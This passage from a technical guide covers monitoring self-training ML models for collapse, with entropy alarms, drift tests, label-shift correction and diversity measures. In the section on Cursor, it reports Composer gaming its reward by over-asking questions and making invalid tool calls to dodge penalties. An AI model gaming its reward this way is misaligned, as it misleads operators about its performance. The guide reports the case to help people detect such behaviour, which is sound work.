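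### Published thresholds and the runs behind them

According to Verma's guide, a slide in per-token entropy from about 0.4 to below 0.05 signals an approaching collapse, and the operator should intervene once entropy has stayed under 0.10 for about ten training steps. Another sign is that the standard deviation of rewards across attempts at the same problem falls to zero. The model then has nothing to learn from, because training works by comparing better attempts with worse ones. Verma also recommends watching for sudden divergence from the original model, spikes in the size of updates, and a rising share of outputs that software cannot parse. Most failing runs, according to the guide, show such signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks.

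With majority-vote rewards, the reward spread adds little information beyond answer entropy, because both measure how much the attempts agree. If a share a of the attempts agrees with the majority, the spread is √(a(1 − a)), which is 0.43 at 75% agreement and 0.22 at 95%. At 100% agreement, both the spread and the answer entropy are zero.

The evidence behind the thresholds comes from Verma's own training runs on one or a few graphics processors. In the fastest collapse, the entropy of a model learning to fix software bugs fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, and its outputs shrank to about four tokens. The ten-step rule would have fired at about step 35, after entropy reached its low point, if entropy fell in a straight line, or at about step 26, just before the low point, if it fell by a constant percentage each step. In another run, the entropy of a model that answered questions by searching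 for documents fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and the model stopped improving. Its entropy began at less than half the guide's normal level and never fell to 0.05.

A different signal, the number of searches per question, gave the warning in four failed experiments with the search model. It became erratic and spiked about 15 steps before the reward fell. As a rule of thumb from these runs, Verma suggests treating 1.5 times the usual number as a warning.

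The guide also describes a false alarm. Verma stopped one run at around step 50 because of low entropy, then resumed it. Accuracy on problems outside the training data rose from 0.586 at step 50 to 0.653 at step 70, the highest in its group. Verma puts entropy in that group of runs at 0.05 to 0.08, below the recommended floor of 0.10, and concludes that low entropy alone is not a reason to stop a run while accuracy is still rising.

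These runs used rewards that a program checked against correct results. None used self-made labels or involved a deployed product that learned from its users. When a system trains on its own answers, every update is expected to lower entropy, so an alarm with a fixed entropy floor may go off even more readily on healthy runs. Verma calls the thresholds starting points. They help in deciding what to plot, but an operator has to set the alarm levels from the system's own history.

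### Testing for a change in entropy

*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) compares new entropies with that history through a running bet. Before deployment, the operator records the model's entropies on a set of held-out inputs. For each new input, u is the share of recorded entropies that are no higher than the new one. If nothing has changed, u is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The test starts with one unit of imaginary money and multiplies it after every input by

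1 + ε(u − 0.5).

The bet, ε, depends only on earlier inputs. A negative ε is a bet that entropies have fallen, and a positive ε is a bet that they have risen. If there has been no change, the factor averages 1 whatever the bet, so the money does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 100 units is then at most 1%.

The test detects a large change quickly. If every new entropy falls below the old median and ε is −1, the money grows by about 24% per input and reaches 100 units after roughly 22 inputs. If the average u moves only from 0.50 to 0.45, reaching 100 takes about 300 inputs even with a well-chosen bet. These figures assume that the recorded entropies represent normal operation accurately and that the inputs are independent. The test also detects any change in entropy, including a harmless one caused by easier inputs.

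The paper also uses the bets to guide adaptation. The model trains towards a target that brings its entropies back in line with the recorded ones, instead of minimising entropy. With ε at −1, an input at the 30th percentile of the recorded entropies gets a target near the 40th, which makes the model slightly less confident. If the test finds no change, ε stays near zero and training hardly alters the model. Adapting this way counters the usual downward push on entropy, but it weakens entropy as an alarm, because a normal reading is no longer evidence that the model is healthy once training holds entropy at its normal level.

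Operators also use "entropy" for a different quantity, the relative entropy between old and new input data. Shikhman (2026), in *Entropy-Triggered Retraining as Nonequilibrium Entropy Production in Deployed Machine Learning Systems*, tested an alarm based on this quantity as a trigger for retraining simple classifiers. On the task of separating normal from abnormal beats in heart-signal recordings, the trigger did much worse than retraining at every step, though it retrained the model only 76 times, 1.5% as often. The average log loss, a penalty for giving the correct label a low probability, was 0.322 with the trigger and 0.129 with retraining at every step, which is equivalent to giving the correct label a probability of 72% instead of 88%.

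Shikhman attributes the failure to changes in how signals relate to labels, which may not show up in the distribution of the signals alone. Prediction entropy has the same weakness while a model is not updating. It then depends only on the inputs, so it does not change if the correct answers to those inputs change.

In the three other tests, the trigger performed nearly as well as constant retraining with far fewer updates. The stock market test is weak evidence, however, because both strategies were slightly worse at predicting whether the market would rise than a coin flip, which scores 0.693. Frequent retraining also used true labels at every step, so its success on heart signals does not suggest that frequent retraining on a model's own labels would be safe.

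### Choosing inputs, windows and thresholds

The fixed probe set gives the cleanest measurement, since a classifier's entropy on it has no sampling noise. Live inputs vary in difficulty, so the operator should compare the live model's entropy on them with the frozen copy's. If the live model's entropy falls from 0.40 to 0.30 bits and the frozen copy's from 0.40 to 0.31, most of the fall comes from easier inputs.

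Average entropy can hide problems with rare cases, just as average accuracy can. If fraud messages make up 2% of traffic and their entropy rises from 0.3 to 0.9 bits, the overall average rises by only 0.012 bits. Averaging entropy separately for each label the frozen copy assigns would make the change visible.

For live inputs, a longer averaging window reduces noise but delays detection. If entropies of individual inputs have a standard deviation of 0.3 bits, an average over 100 inputs is typically off by 0.03 bits and an average over 1,000 by about 0.01. An eight-week average, however, lags a steady drift by three and a half weeks. Windows should also not mix model versions, because an average that spans an update blurs the change it is supposed to reveal.

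An absolute threshold such as 0.10 suits only the model, task and unit it came from. A relative threshold, such as a drop of three standard deviations from the baseline, transfers better if the baseline stays fixed. Shikhman's trigger instead compares each reading with a moving average that has a half-life of 50 steps. If prediction entropy fell by 0.01 standard deviations per step, this average would lag by about 72 steps. The gap between the two would level off at about 0.7 standard deviations, well below the trigger level of 2, even though entropy would have fallen by ten standard deviations after 1,000 steps.

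The operator of a very confident model needs to measure changes in entropy as a ratio as well as a difference. A rise in confidence from 99% to 99.9% lowers entropy by only 0.07 bits, but this is a sevenfold reduction. The operator should also set an upper limit on entropy, because per-token entropy rose in the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed.

Sampling temperature can change the measured entropy even when the model stays the same. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 turns a 90/10 split into 98.8/1.2 and cuts its entropy from 0.47 to 0.10 bits. At temperature zero, every attempt gives the same answer, so the entropy over final answers is always zero. The operator should calculate entropy from the model's unadjusted probabilities, or at least use the same temperature for all measurements, even if the product uses a different one.

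Raising the temperature in the live product can hide drift. Hwang and Hwang found that a higher sampling temperature changes how fast majority-vote training collapses but not whether it does. Suppose a model's split between two answers drifts from 90/10 to 98.8/1.2, and the operator, noticing repetitive answers, raises the temperature from 1 to 2. Users again see a 90/10 split, and entropy measured from the live answers returns to 0.47 bits, but the model has not recovered.

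## Watching the mix of outputs

Marginal entropy summarizes the output distribution in one number, which can stay the same while the mix of answers changes. A classifier that answers A for 80% of inputs and B for 20% has a marginal entropy of 0.72 bits, and so does one that answers A for 20% and B for 80%. An operator who compares the share of each label would notice the swap. Operators can also compare the shares of an assistant's actions, such as editing a file or asking a question.

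### Comparing two windows

The comparison needs a reference window of outputs, ideally from before the first self-update, and a current window from a single model version. Suppose the message sorter handled 1,000 messages in each window.

| Label | Reference week | Current week | Change (points) | Contribution to chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 930 | +3.0 | 0.5 |
| Advertising | 80 | 62 | −1.8 | 2.3 |
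| Fraud | 20 | 8 | −1.2 | 5.1 |

Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes, is 3 points here. It is the smallest share of outputs that would have to change to turn one mix into the other. Two samples of this size from an unchanged mix would differ by about 1.3 points on average by chance.

A chi-square test compares each count with the count expected if both weeks had the same mix. For fraud the expected count is 14 a week, so the contribution is (20 − 14)²/14 + (8 − 14)²/14, or 5.1. The total is 7.9, and with three labels chance produces a total that large about 2% of the time. Fraud accounts for two-thirds of the chi-square total but only a fifth of the total variation, so the test is the better choice for someone worried about rare labels. A common mistake is to treat the reference shares as exact when they also come from a sample. In this example, that mistake would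 raise the total to 12.25 and make the change look ten times less likely to be due to chance.

The third common distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q log₂(q/p), where p is a label's reference share and q is its current share. Here it is 0.011 bits. Swapping the two windows can change the result. If the sorter relabelled every fraud message as ordinary, this version would be only 0.029 bits, while the reverse version, Σ p log₂(p/q), would be infinite. Adding 0.5 to every label's count keeps the reverse version finite.

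For a given change in the mix, the chi-square total, unlike total variation, grows with the number of messages. At 100,000 messages a week, a rise in the share of ordinary messages from 90.0% to 90.4% would look statistically significant, though it may not matter to anyone. The operator should use the test to judge whether the mix has changed and total variation to judge how much.

Total variation is hard to interpret when there are many labels. With 1,000 equally common labels and 1,000 inputs per window, two samples from the same mix would differ by about 52 points. The operator can group the labels, use larger windows, or track a simpler figure. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) periodically re-classifies a stored bank of entries with the current model and records the share that goes to the largest class. A burst of similar live inputs would raise the largest class's share of live traffic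 but does not directly raise its share of the bank.

### Labels that vanish

Hoang, Vo and Do, whose *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* supplied the formal definition of collapse, state it in symbols. Let Y be the correct category of an input and Ŷ the predicted one. A model has collapsed from step τ if, for some set S of categories,

Pr(Y ∈ S) > 0, but Pr(Ŷ ∈ S) → 0 as t → τ.

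Counting outputs can establish only the second half of the definition, that the model has stopped predicting the categories in S. A filter that stops reporting Christmas scams in March may be working correctly, so someone has to check whether any scams arrived. The definition also describes an end state, so a model that still reports one fraud in ten does not count as collapsed, although it is already doing harm.

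The paper explains how collapse happens with a model of two overlapping groups of points on a line. In its simulation, class 0 is centred at 0 and class 1 at 2, with equal numbers in each. A classifier stores an estimated centre and spread for each class. It labels each point in a new batch with the class that fits it better, then moves its estimates slightly towards the points it has just labelled. The researchers deliberately relabel some class 1 points as class 0, and ε is the share of points labelled 0 that belong to class 1.

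In the theory, errors go only one way, so every true 0 receives the label 0. If p₀ is the true share of class 0, its predicted share is therefore

p₀ / (1 − ε).

With p₀ at 50%, the predicted share is 56% when ε is 10%, 63% at 20%, 71% at 30%, 83% at 40% and 100% at 50%. The share rises faster as ε grows. An operator who knew that the true share was constant could calculate the error from the output distribution, but in most deployments nobody knows this.

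The wrong labels also drag the estimated centre of class 0 towards class 1. If d is the distance still separating that centre from the true centre of class 1, and D is the original distance, then d keeps shrinking as long as

ε > 1 − d/D.

At the start d equals D, so any error moves the centre. If ε stays at 20%, the centre moves from 0 to 0.4 and stops. Collapse therefore requires the error rate to keep rising, and the shifted centre helps to raise it. If the spreads stay equal, a centre at 0.4 moves the boundary between the classes from 1.0 to 1.2, which increases the share of class 1 points on the wrong side from 16% to 21%.

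When Hoang and colleagues relabelled 10% of the correctly identified class 1 points at every step, the two estimated groups merged into one that covered all the data. Without the relabelling, the classifier stayed accurate. In the theory, the risk of such a merger depends on the class shares, the update rate, the error rate and the distance between the classes.

### Returning to the same conditions

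The paper's main experiment tests an adapting classifier on images with a series of corruptions, such as fog, blur and noise, and repeats the series 20 times. Images of the same category tend to arrive together, as they would from a real camera. The table gives error rates in per cent on a corrupted version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Without adaptation, the model's error rate is 82%. EATA, RoTTA and TRIBE are adaptation methods, RDumb restores the original weights at fixed intervals, and PeTTA is the paper's own method.

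| Method | Visit 1 | Visit 5 | Visit 10 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EATA | 60.4 | 79.1 | 96.9 | 99.0 |
| RoTTA | 68.3 | 68.4 | 96.6 | 99.6 |
| TRIBE | 63.6 | 69.6 | 79.8 | 99.9 |
| RDumb | 72.2 | 72.2 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| PeTTA | 65.3 | 59.4 | 60.0 | 60.2 |

EATA had the lowest error on the first visit but was almost always wrong by the tenth. RoTTA improved until the third visit, when its error was 61.8%, and then got worse, so anyone who ended a trial at the third visit would have recommended RoTTA.

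On a smaller dataset with ten categories, the collapsed RoTTA model labeled almost every animal as a deer and vehicles as airplanes. Categories were most likely to merge if the original model already represented them similarly. An operator can therefore list the most similar pairs before deployment, then watch whether the model starts predicting one category in a pair more often and the other less often.

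PeTTA does not measure the output distribution. It looks at the model's internal features, the numbers from which the last layer computes its answer. For each category, it compares the running average of these features with their average on the original data. If m is the squared distance between the averages, with each feature scaled by its normal variation, the divergence is

γ = 1 − e^(−m).

PeTTA averages γ over the categories predicted in the current batch. As γ rises, it slows the updates and pulls the model harder towards its original weights. γ is 0.22 if one feature's average moves by half a standard deviation, but 0.98 if 100 features each move by a fifth of a standard deviation, so it can approach its maximum long before the answers look wrong. A category that the model no longer predicts also drops out of the average. An operator who uses γ as a warning signal should plot m for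 each category and record when the model last predicted it.

Later studies have mostly confirmed PeTTA's stability but not its lead over other methods. *One Pool Is Not Enough* (2026) repeated the 20 visits. In one test, PeTTA's error stayed near 35%, while TRIBE's rose from 33.8% to 44.9%. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) examines methods in which a "teacher" copy of the model labels the inputs, and a "student" copy learns from those labels and gradually updates the teacher. The best variant that never updated the teacher had an average accuracy of 50.4%, against 46.6% for PeTTA. This is further evidence for keeping one model fixed to stabilise the labels.

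The studies disagree about some methods. On a long stream of gradually changing corruptions, *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework* measured 13.7% accuracy for PeTTA and 16.8% for the unadapted model. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) found PeTTA ahead of the unadapted model at all three difficulty levels of that benchmark, although PeTTA's accuracy was only 6% on the hardest. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) calls RoTTA stable over repeated rounds on the ten-category images, but Hoang and colleagues saw its error climb from 24.6% to 70.3% on those images. Before choosing a method for its stability, it helps to check how many rounds the test lasted and whether similar inputs arrived together.

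Lim and colleagues watch the output mix directly. Their signal is close to marginal entropy with the sign reversed, and they reset part of the model when it rises above its own running average. On one hard stream, the signal's correlation with accuracy had a magnitude of 0.88. They average the model's raw scores before converting them into probabilities, which gives confident predictions more weight. If one input gets a 99.8% probability of A and another gets 27%, the ordinary average is 63%, but averaging the scores first gives 92%. Accuracy on the hardest stream fell to 0.69% when they used ordinary averages instead.

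*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) instead triggers resets using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each new prediction and a running average. Over nine streams of a million images, accuracy averaged 43.75%, compared with 41.61% for resets at fixed intervals. Mishra warns that the signal may be unreliable when some classes are much more common than others. Lim and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem that, without labels, nobody can determine whether skewed predictions come from collapse or from skewed data. They accept the false alarms because extra resets improved accuracy in one of their tests. That reasoning suits an automatic reset that has little downside, but not an alarm that an engineer has to respond to.

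### A falling edit rate at Cursor

The clearest case from a live product is Cursor's coding assistant, Composer, which Jackson and colleagues described in 2026. Each five-hour training cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor converts the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version on its evaluation suites and releases it if there is no significant regression.

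Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits to users' code. A bad edit could lower the reward, but a clarifying question could not, because it contained no code to penalise. Training therefore made Composer more likely to answer a risky request with a question. Cursor wanted questions when a request was ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking too many. According to Jackson and colleagues, the rate of editing would have fallen sharply without intervention. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the rate.

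Another fault in the same system changed the mix of actions. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer could therefore avoid a bad reward by making an invalid call on a task it was likely to fail, and training encouraged such calls. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

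Jackson and colleagues published a chart of the edit rate but did not report an alarm threshold, how long the fall took to discover, or the number of false alarms. The case shows that tracking an action's share can expose this kind of drift in practice, but not how early or how reliably. Cursor deploys only versions that pass its evaluations, so those evaluations apparently did not stop the change. Similarly, the dog classifier's bias grew while its accuracy rose. With a new version every five hours, a weekly review of the edit rate could come 33 versions late.

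A falling share is sometimes intended. Cursor also uses whether users accept suggestions to train Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next change. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, its average reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 25%. Below that level, the model gets a higher average reward by showing nothing. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

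Multiplying the two figures helps tell the cases apart. For Tab, 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01, so if the number of requests was the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. Suppose instead that a coding assistant's edit rate falls from 60% to 40% of requests while the share of edits that users keep rises from 70% to 80%. Edits look better, but the number that users keep falls from 42 to 32 per 100 requests. Some of the missing edits may have been unnecessary, so the operator would need to read a sample of the questions that replaced them.

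Cursor could count edits because they were an obvious category. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a change nobody had thought to count, a rise in ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin". After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and OpenAI examined its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked colleagues to include the word, and they found that its use had risen by 175%. OpenAI did not consider this alarming and found the cause only after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

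A reward meant to encourage ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality had favoured metaphors with creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses. Separate counts for each personality would have revealed the source much sooner than an overall count. The habit also spread to responses without the personality, and some outputs containing it became training data for later models. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and it used the creature words even more than GPT-5.4 had.

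### When the correct answers change

All these distances react to changes in the world as well as in the model. Suppose a model that tests for a disease flags 90% of patients who are ill and 5% of those who are healthy. If 10% of patients are ill, it flags 9% + 4.5% = 13.5% of all patients. If the share who are ill rises to 20%, it flags 18% + 4% = 22%. With 1,000 patients in each window, a chi-square test would find very strong evidence of a change, though the model has no new fault.

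A confusion matrix corrects for this. It records how often the model gives each label to inputs of each true class, as measured on labelled data. With two classes, the calculation is

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate),

which gives (0.22 − 0.05)/0.85 = 20%. With more classes, the predicted shares equal the matrix multiplied by the true shares, so the operator inverts the matrix. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed the theory of this method for modern classifiers, and later learned that epidemiologists had used a similar one in the 1960s. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still lists it among the two leading approaches. The other is a maximum-likelihood method that repeatedly re-estimates the class shares from the model's probabilities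 until they stop changing.

The correction magnifies noise when the classifier is weak. With 1,000 patients, the 22% is typically off by 1.3 points, and dividing by 0.85 raises that to 1.5. If the sensitivity were 60% and the false-positive rate 40%, the operator would divide by 0.20, and the typical error would be about 8 points. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that inverting the matrix can also amplify small errors in it.

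The method also assumes that inputs within each class stay the same and only the class shares change, a condition that *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) restates. A flu season may meet this condition, but a new X-ray machine that makes healthy lungs look cloudy would not. The proof by Lipton and colleagues also requires a fixed classifier, so it does not cover one that updates itself. In the second column below, the disease is as common as before, but updates have made the model flag patients more readily.

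| | Disease doubles | Model drifts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 20% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 94% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 14% |
| Patients flagged | 22% | 22% |
| Estimate using the original matrix | 20% | 20% |
| Flagged patients who are ill | 82% | 43% |
| Patients flagged by the frozen copy | 22% | 13.5% |

The original matrix gives the same reassuring estimate in both columns. In the second column, the epidemic it indicates is a result of the model's errors, and most of the flagged patients are healthy.

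The operator can make the distinction with the frozen copy, because the matrix still describes it. *Adapting to Online Label Shift* likewise estimates the class shares with its fixed initial model. In the drift case, the copy flags 13.5%, which gives a correct estimate of 10%, and the gap between 13.5% and the live model's 22% must come from the updates. The gap alone does not prove harm, since an improved model with a sensitivity of 98% and a false-positive rate of 2% would flag 11.6%, which also differs from the copy's figure. To find out whether the updates improved or harmed the live model, the operator needs fresh labels to build a new confusion matrix for it.

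A model can also drift while its output shares stay the same. For example, a lender's live model and its frozen copy might both approve 73% of applicants but disagree on 12% of applicants, with 6% moving in each direction. Lim and colleagues compute this kind of disagreement rate to adjust their method, and an operator who already runs a frozen copy needs nothing else to compute it. The rate would still miss cases where the model makes the same decision for a new reason. *Recursive Governance* (2026) raises this problem for an agent with a steady 73% approval rate, since an attacker might be able to exploit the new reasons. It proposes also tracking the agent's written reasoning, but only as a prompt for review, because the stated reasons may not be the real ones.

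## Watching diversity and rare outputs

Comparing the share of each output is practical for a message sorter with three labels, but a language model can give thousands of different answers, most of them rare. When the model trains on its own outputs, the rare answers usually disappear first, and many may be gone by the time the common ones change noticeably.

### Why the tail goes first

Suppose a model gives a certain answer once in 1,000 outputs, and the operator trains each new version only on 1,000 outputs of the previous one. On average the answer appears once in each training set, but there is a 37% chance that it doesn't appear at all. A new version that copies its training data exactly will then never give that answer, so no later training set will contain it either. Riis (2026) gives the general formula in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*. An output with share p is missing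 from M samples with probability

(1 − p)^M.

This process is not biased against rare answers. Riis proves that an output's expected share stays the same from round to round, because some rare answers appear two or three times by luck and these gains balance the losses. But gains can later reverse, and an answer that vanishes cannot return. The answer in the example has a 73% chance of vanishing within five rounds and an 84% chance within ten. An answer with a 1% share has only an 18% chance of vanishing within ten rounds. An operator who tracked the total share of many rare answers might see little change while most of them vanished.

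Hardt's proof that exact copying leaves a model unchanged assumes unlimited data. The loss here comes entirely from the limited sample, so it can occur without sharpening.

Real language models often lose rare outputs faster than they would by chance alone. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), training favours frequent patterns, and standard generation methods cut off the least likely options. For example, a common setting called top-p limits each choice of token to the most likely ones that together hold, say, 95% of the probability. If the rare options hold the last 1%, this removes all of them in a single round.

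### The 2024 demonstration and the replies

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) give the best-known demonstration of this loss of diversity in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They call the loss of information about the tail of the distribution, where the rare cases are, "early model collapse". They call the stage at which the outputs bear little resemblance to the original data "late model collapse". They also show that a model that repeatedly makes an exact copy of a limited sample of its own outputs must eventually produce only one output.

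They also fine-tuned successive generations of OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, each on text generated by the previous one. Later generations produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some text it would never have produced. When each round of training included 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

The experiment is weaker evidence of tail loss than the mathematics. The models wrote their text with beam search, which favours likely text, and this preference also increased repetition in Taori and Hashimoto's experiment. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the results show new errors but do not show the tail disappearing. They note that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

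Keeping the original data in the training set can prevent error from rising. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained series of small language models on children's stories. Each model wrote a new dataset as large as the original. The error on test stories rose with every round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to all the earlier ones.

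But these were average errors, which can hide changes in the tail. In the same study, image models that kept all earlier data still generated faces of both genders but no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses. Schaeffer and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, acknowledge that nobody had connected the results on retained data to the tail. They expect some real tail data to be lost, but say it is unclear how much or how quickly.

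Even for average error, the theory offers no general guarantee against degradation. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse if the models meet certain regularity conditions, but that some models collapse severely even when data accumulates. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds in a simplified model that mixing in real data generally doesn't eliminate degradation unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero.

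Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that total collapse can be very slow. With exact copying, the expected number of rounds until only one output remains is proportional to the number of training samples times the entropy of the original data. For models trained on the whole internet, they estimate trillions of rounds. A product that retrains every week on a few thousand of its own outputs can collapse much sooner, and its rare outputs can vanish within a few rounds.

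Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured the tail directly by counting the distinct rare words (those outside the 1,000 most frequent) in each training set. The table shows how many remained, relative to the first training set. The simple model, which predicts each word from the two before it, learned from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. OPT-125m learned from the same kind of text as in the 2024 study, but generated text by random sampling.

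| Fresh human text in each round | Simple model, rare words left after 12 rounds | Growth in perplexity | OPT-125m, rare words left after 10 rounds | Perplexity (47 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 7.7-fold | 59% | 102 |
| 10% | 49% | 2.8-fold | 69% | 68 |
| 30% | 75% | 1.6-fold | 81% | 56 |
| 50% | 86% | 1.3-fold | 89% | 52 |

Chance alone explains the simple model's losses. A calculation based only on word frequencies predicted them to within 3 percentage points in every round. For OPT-125m without fresh text, the same calculation predicted that 33% of the rare words would remain, but 59% did. This is probably because every generation started from the original pretrained weights, which could still produce words that had dropped out of the training data. A lost output can therefore return if the operator restarts training from an older model.

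Systems that update their current weights don't have this reserve. Le tested both approaches on abstracts of scientific papers, with 30% fresh text in each round, and measured the increase in prediction error relative to models trained only on fresh text. Restarting from the pretrained weights raised the error by 0.48 nats per rare word and 0.21 per frequent word, and the errors then levelled off. Updating the current weights raised the error on rare words by 0.83 nats, and it was still rising.

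When Le kept all the earlier training data, the training sets retained every rare word. This was guaranteed because they still included the first training set, so it doesn't show that the model still uses those words. Despite the retained data, the simple model's perplexity on human text rose by 30%.

### Entropy hardly changes

Suppose ten common answers share 99% of a model's outputs equally, and 1,000 rare answers share the other 1%. The marginal entropy is

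0.99 × log₂(10/0.99) + 0.01 × log₂(1,000/0.01) = 3.47 bits.

If all the rare answers disappear, ten equally common ones remain and the entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The model has lost 99% of its distinct answers, but its entropy has fallen by only 4%. If entropy is estimated from 1,000 outputs, the measured fall would be closer to 2%, because small samples underestimate how much the rare answers contributed before they disappeared.

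A partial loss is even harder to detect. If half the rare answers disappear and the other half become twice as common, the entropy falls by only 0.01 bits, or 0.3%.

### Counting distinct and unseen outputs

Counting distinct outputs gives each rare answer the same weight as a common one, but the count depends heavily on sample size, so operators should compare only samples of equal size. In the example, a sample of 1,000 outputs contains only about 20 of the 1,010 possible answers.

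The Good–Turing estimate uses the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate the total probability of everything that does not appear, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) explains. If 10 of 1,000 outputs appear only once, outputs not yet seen make up about 1% of what the model produces. Ecologists use the same method to account for species they have not yet observed. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that the estimate's systematic error shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size.

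The table applies both measures to the example, before and after half the rare answers disappear and the rest become twice as common.

| Outputs sampled | Distinct answers, before | Distinct answers, after | Good–Turing estimate, before | Good–Turing estimate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 0.99% | 0.98% |
| 10,000 | 105 | 101 | 0.90% | 0.82% |
| 100,000 | 642 | 442 | 0.37% | 0.14% |

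If every rare answer vanished, both measures would detect the loss with only 1,000 outputs, since the count would drop to 10 and the estimate to zero. But neither can reliably detect the loss of half the rare answers, even with 10,000 outputs, because the differences are no larger than sampling noise. The Good–Turing estimate measures the total probability of the unseen outputs, not how many there are. It can also fail for some kinds of tail, and *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator of that probability is accurate in relative terms for every distribution, however large the sample.

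Both measures also count mistakes as diversity. A model that starts inventing words will produce more distinct outputs and more that appear only once. Le tried filtering the simple model's training data in favour of rare words. This kept 56% of the rare words instead of 20%, but perplexity grew 12.3-fold instead of 7.7-fold, because the filter also kept the errors around those words. Almost every long free-form answer is unique, so the operator has to group such answers, for instance by final answer, before applying either measure.

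### Repeated word sequences and embeddings

For free-form text, operators often count word sequences instead of whole outputs. Distinct-2 is the number of different word pairs divided by the total number of pairs. It falls when a model repeats phrases, but also when the sample gets longer, since pairs such as "of the" keep recurring.

The number of different three-word sequences in a model's output can stay high while rare words disappear. In one version of Le's experiment, OPT-125m trained on a random half of its own outputs. After ten rounds, it still produced 940 different three-word sequences per 1,000 words, though only 57% of the rare words remained. When Le instead kept the half to which the model assigned the highest probability, the figures dropped to 267 sequences and 5% of the rare words. An operator who filters generated text for fluency may also be selecting the model's most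 probable outputs.

Another measure squares each word sequence's share and adds up the results. Dividing 1 by this total gives the effective number of sequences, which is how many equally common sequences would give the same total. Squaring gives rare sequences almost no weight. In the example above, the effective number of whole answers falls only from 10.2 to 10 when all 1,000 rare answers disappear.

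Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, can group outputs that differ in wording but not in meaning, because texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To get an effective number of kinds, the operator calculates the similarity of every pair of outputs, puts the results in a table and divides each entry by the number of outputs. The table's eigenvalues describe how the outputs spread in different directions, and they add up to 1. Raising 2 to the power of their entropy gives the effective number. The Vendi score is one version of this measure.

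If a model gives two unrelated answers equally often, the effective number of answers is 2. If their similarity is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the effective number is 1.38. This measure sensibly counts paraphrases as less than separate answers, but, like entropy, it changes little when rare answers disappear. Even if all the answers in the earlier example were unrelated, losing the 1,000 rare ones would lower the effective number only from 11.1 to 10. The result also depends on the embedding model, which may rate "safe with alcohol" and "unsafe with alcohol" as nearly the same.

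### The spectral measure in SIGMA

*SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses eigenvalues in a way that gives more weight to minor variation. It represents each output by an embedding of 384 numbers and calculates 384 eigenvalues, each measuring how much the outputs vary in one direction. Its main measure is the sum of the logarithms of these eigenvalues. Halving any eigenvalue lowers the sum by about 0.69, whether that direction holds a third of the total variation or a thousandth. A small added constant keeps the sum finite if the outputs stop varying in some direction.

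This sum still doesn't count individual rare outputs, so a rare answer can disappear without changing it much if other answers vary in the same directions.

The method requires more than 384 outputs, preferably the same number each time. The paper subtracts a term meant to correct for sample size, but the correction is incomplete at ordinary sample sizes. If the embeddings were normally distributed, using 1,500 outputs instead of 3,000 would lower the corrected measure by about 28 even if the model hadn't changed.

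Gu and colleagues trained OPT-125m for 50 generations on its own responses to passages of technical documentation. They kept the evaluation prompts, sampling settings and embedding model the same. In one run, each generation restarted from the original weights, and in the other it continued from the previous generation's weights. The table shows the change in the measure since the start.

| Generation | Restarted from original weights | Weights carried forward |
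|---|---|---|
| 1 | −51 | −51 |
| 5 | −139 | −127 |
| 10 | −150 | −589 |
| 16 | −169 | −266 |
| 20 | −136 | −1,223 |
| 35 | −159 | −305 |
| 42 | −152 | −2,192 |
| 50 | −151 | −1,537 |

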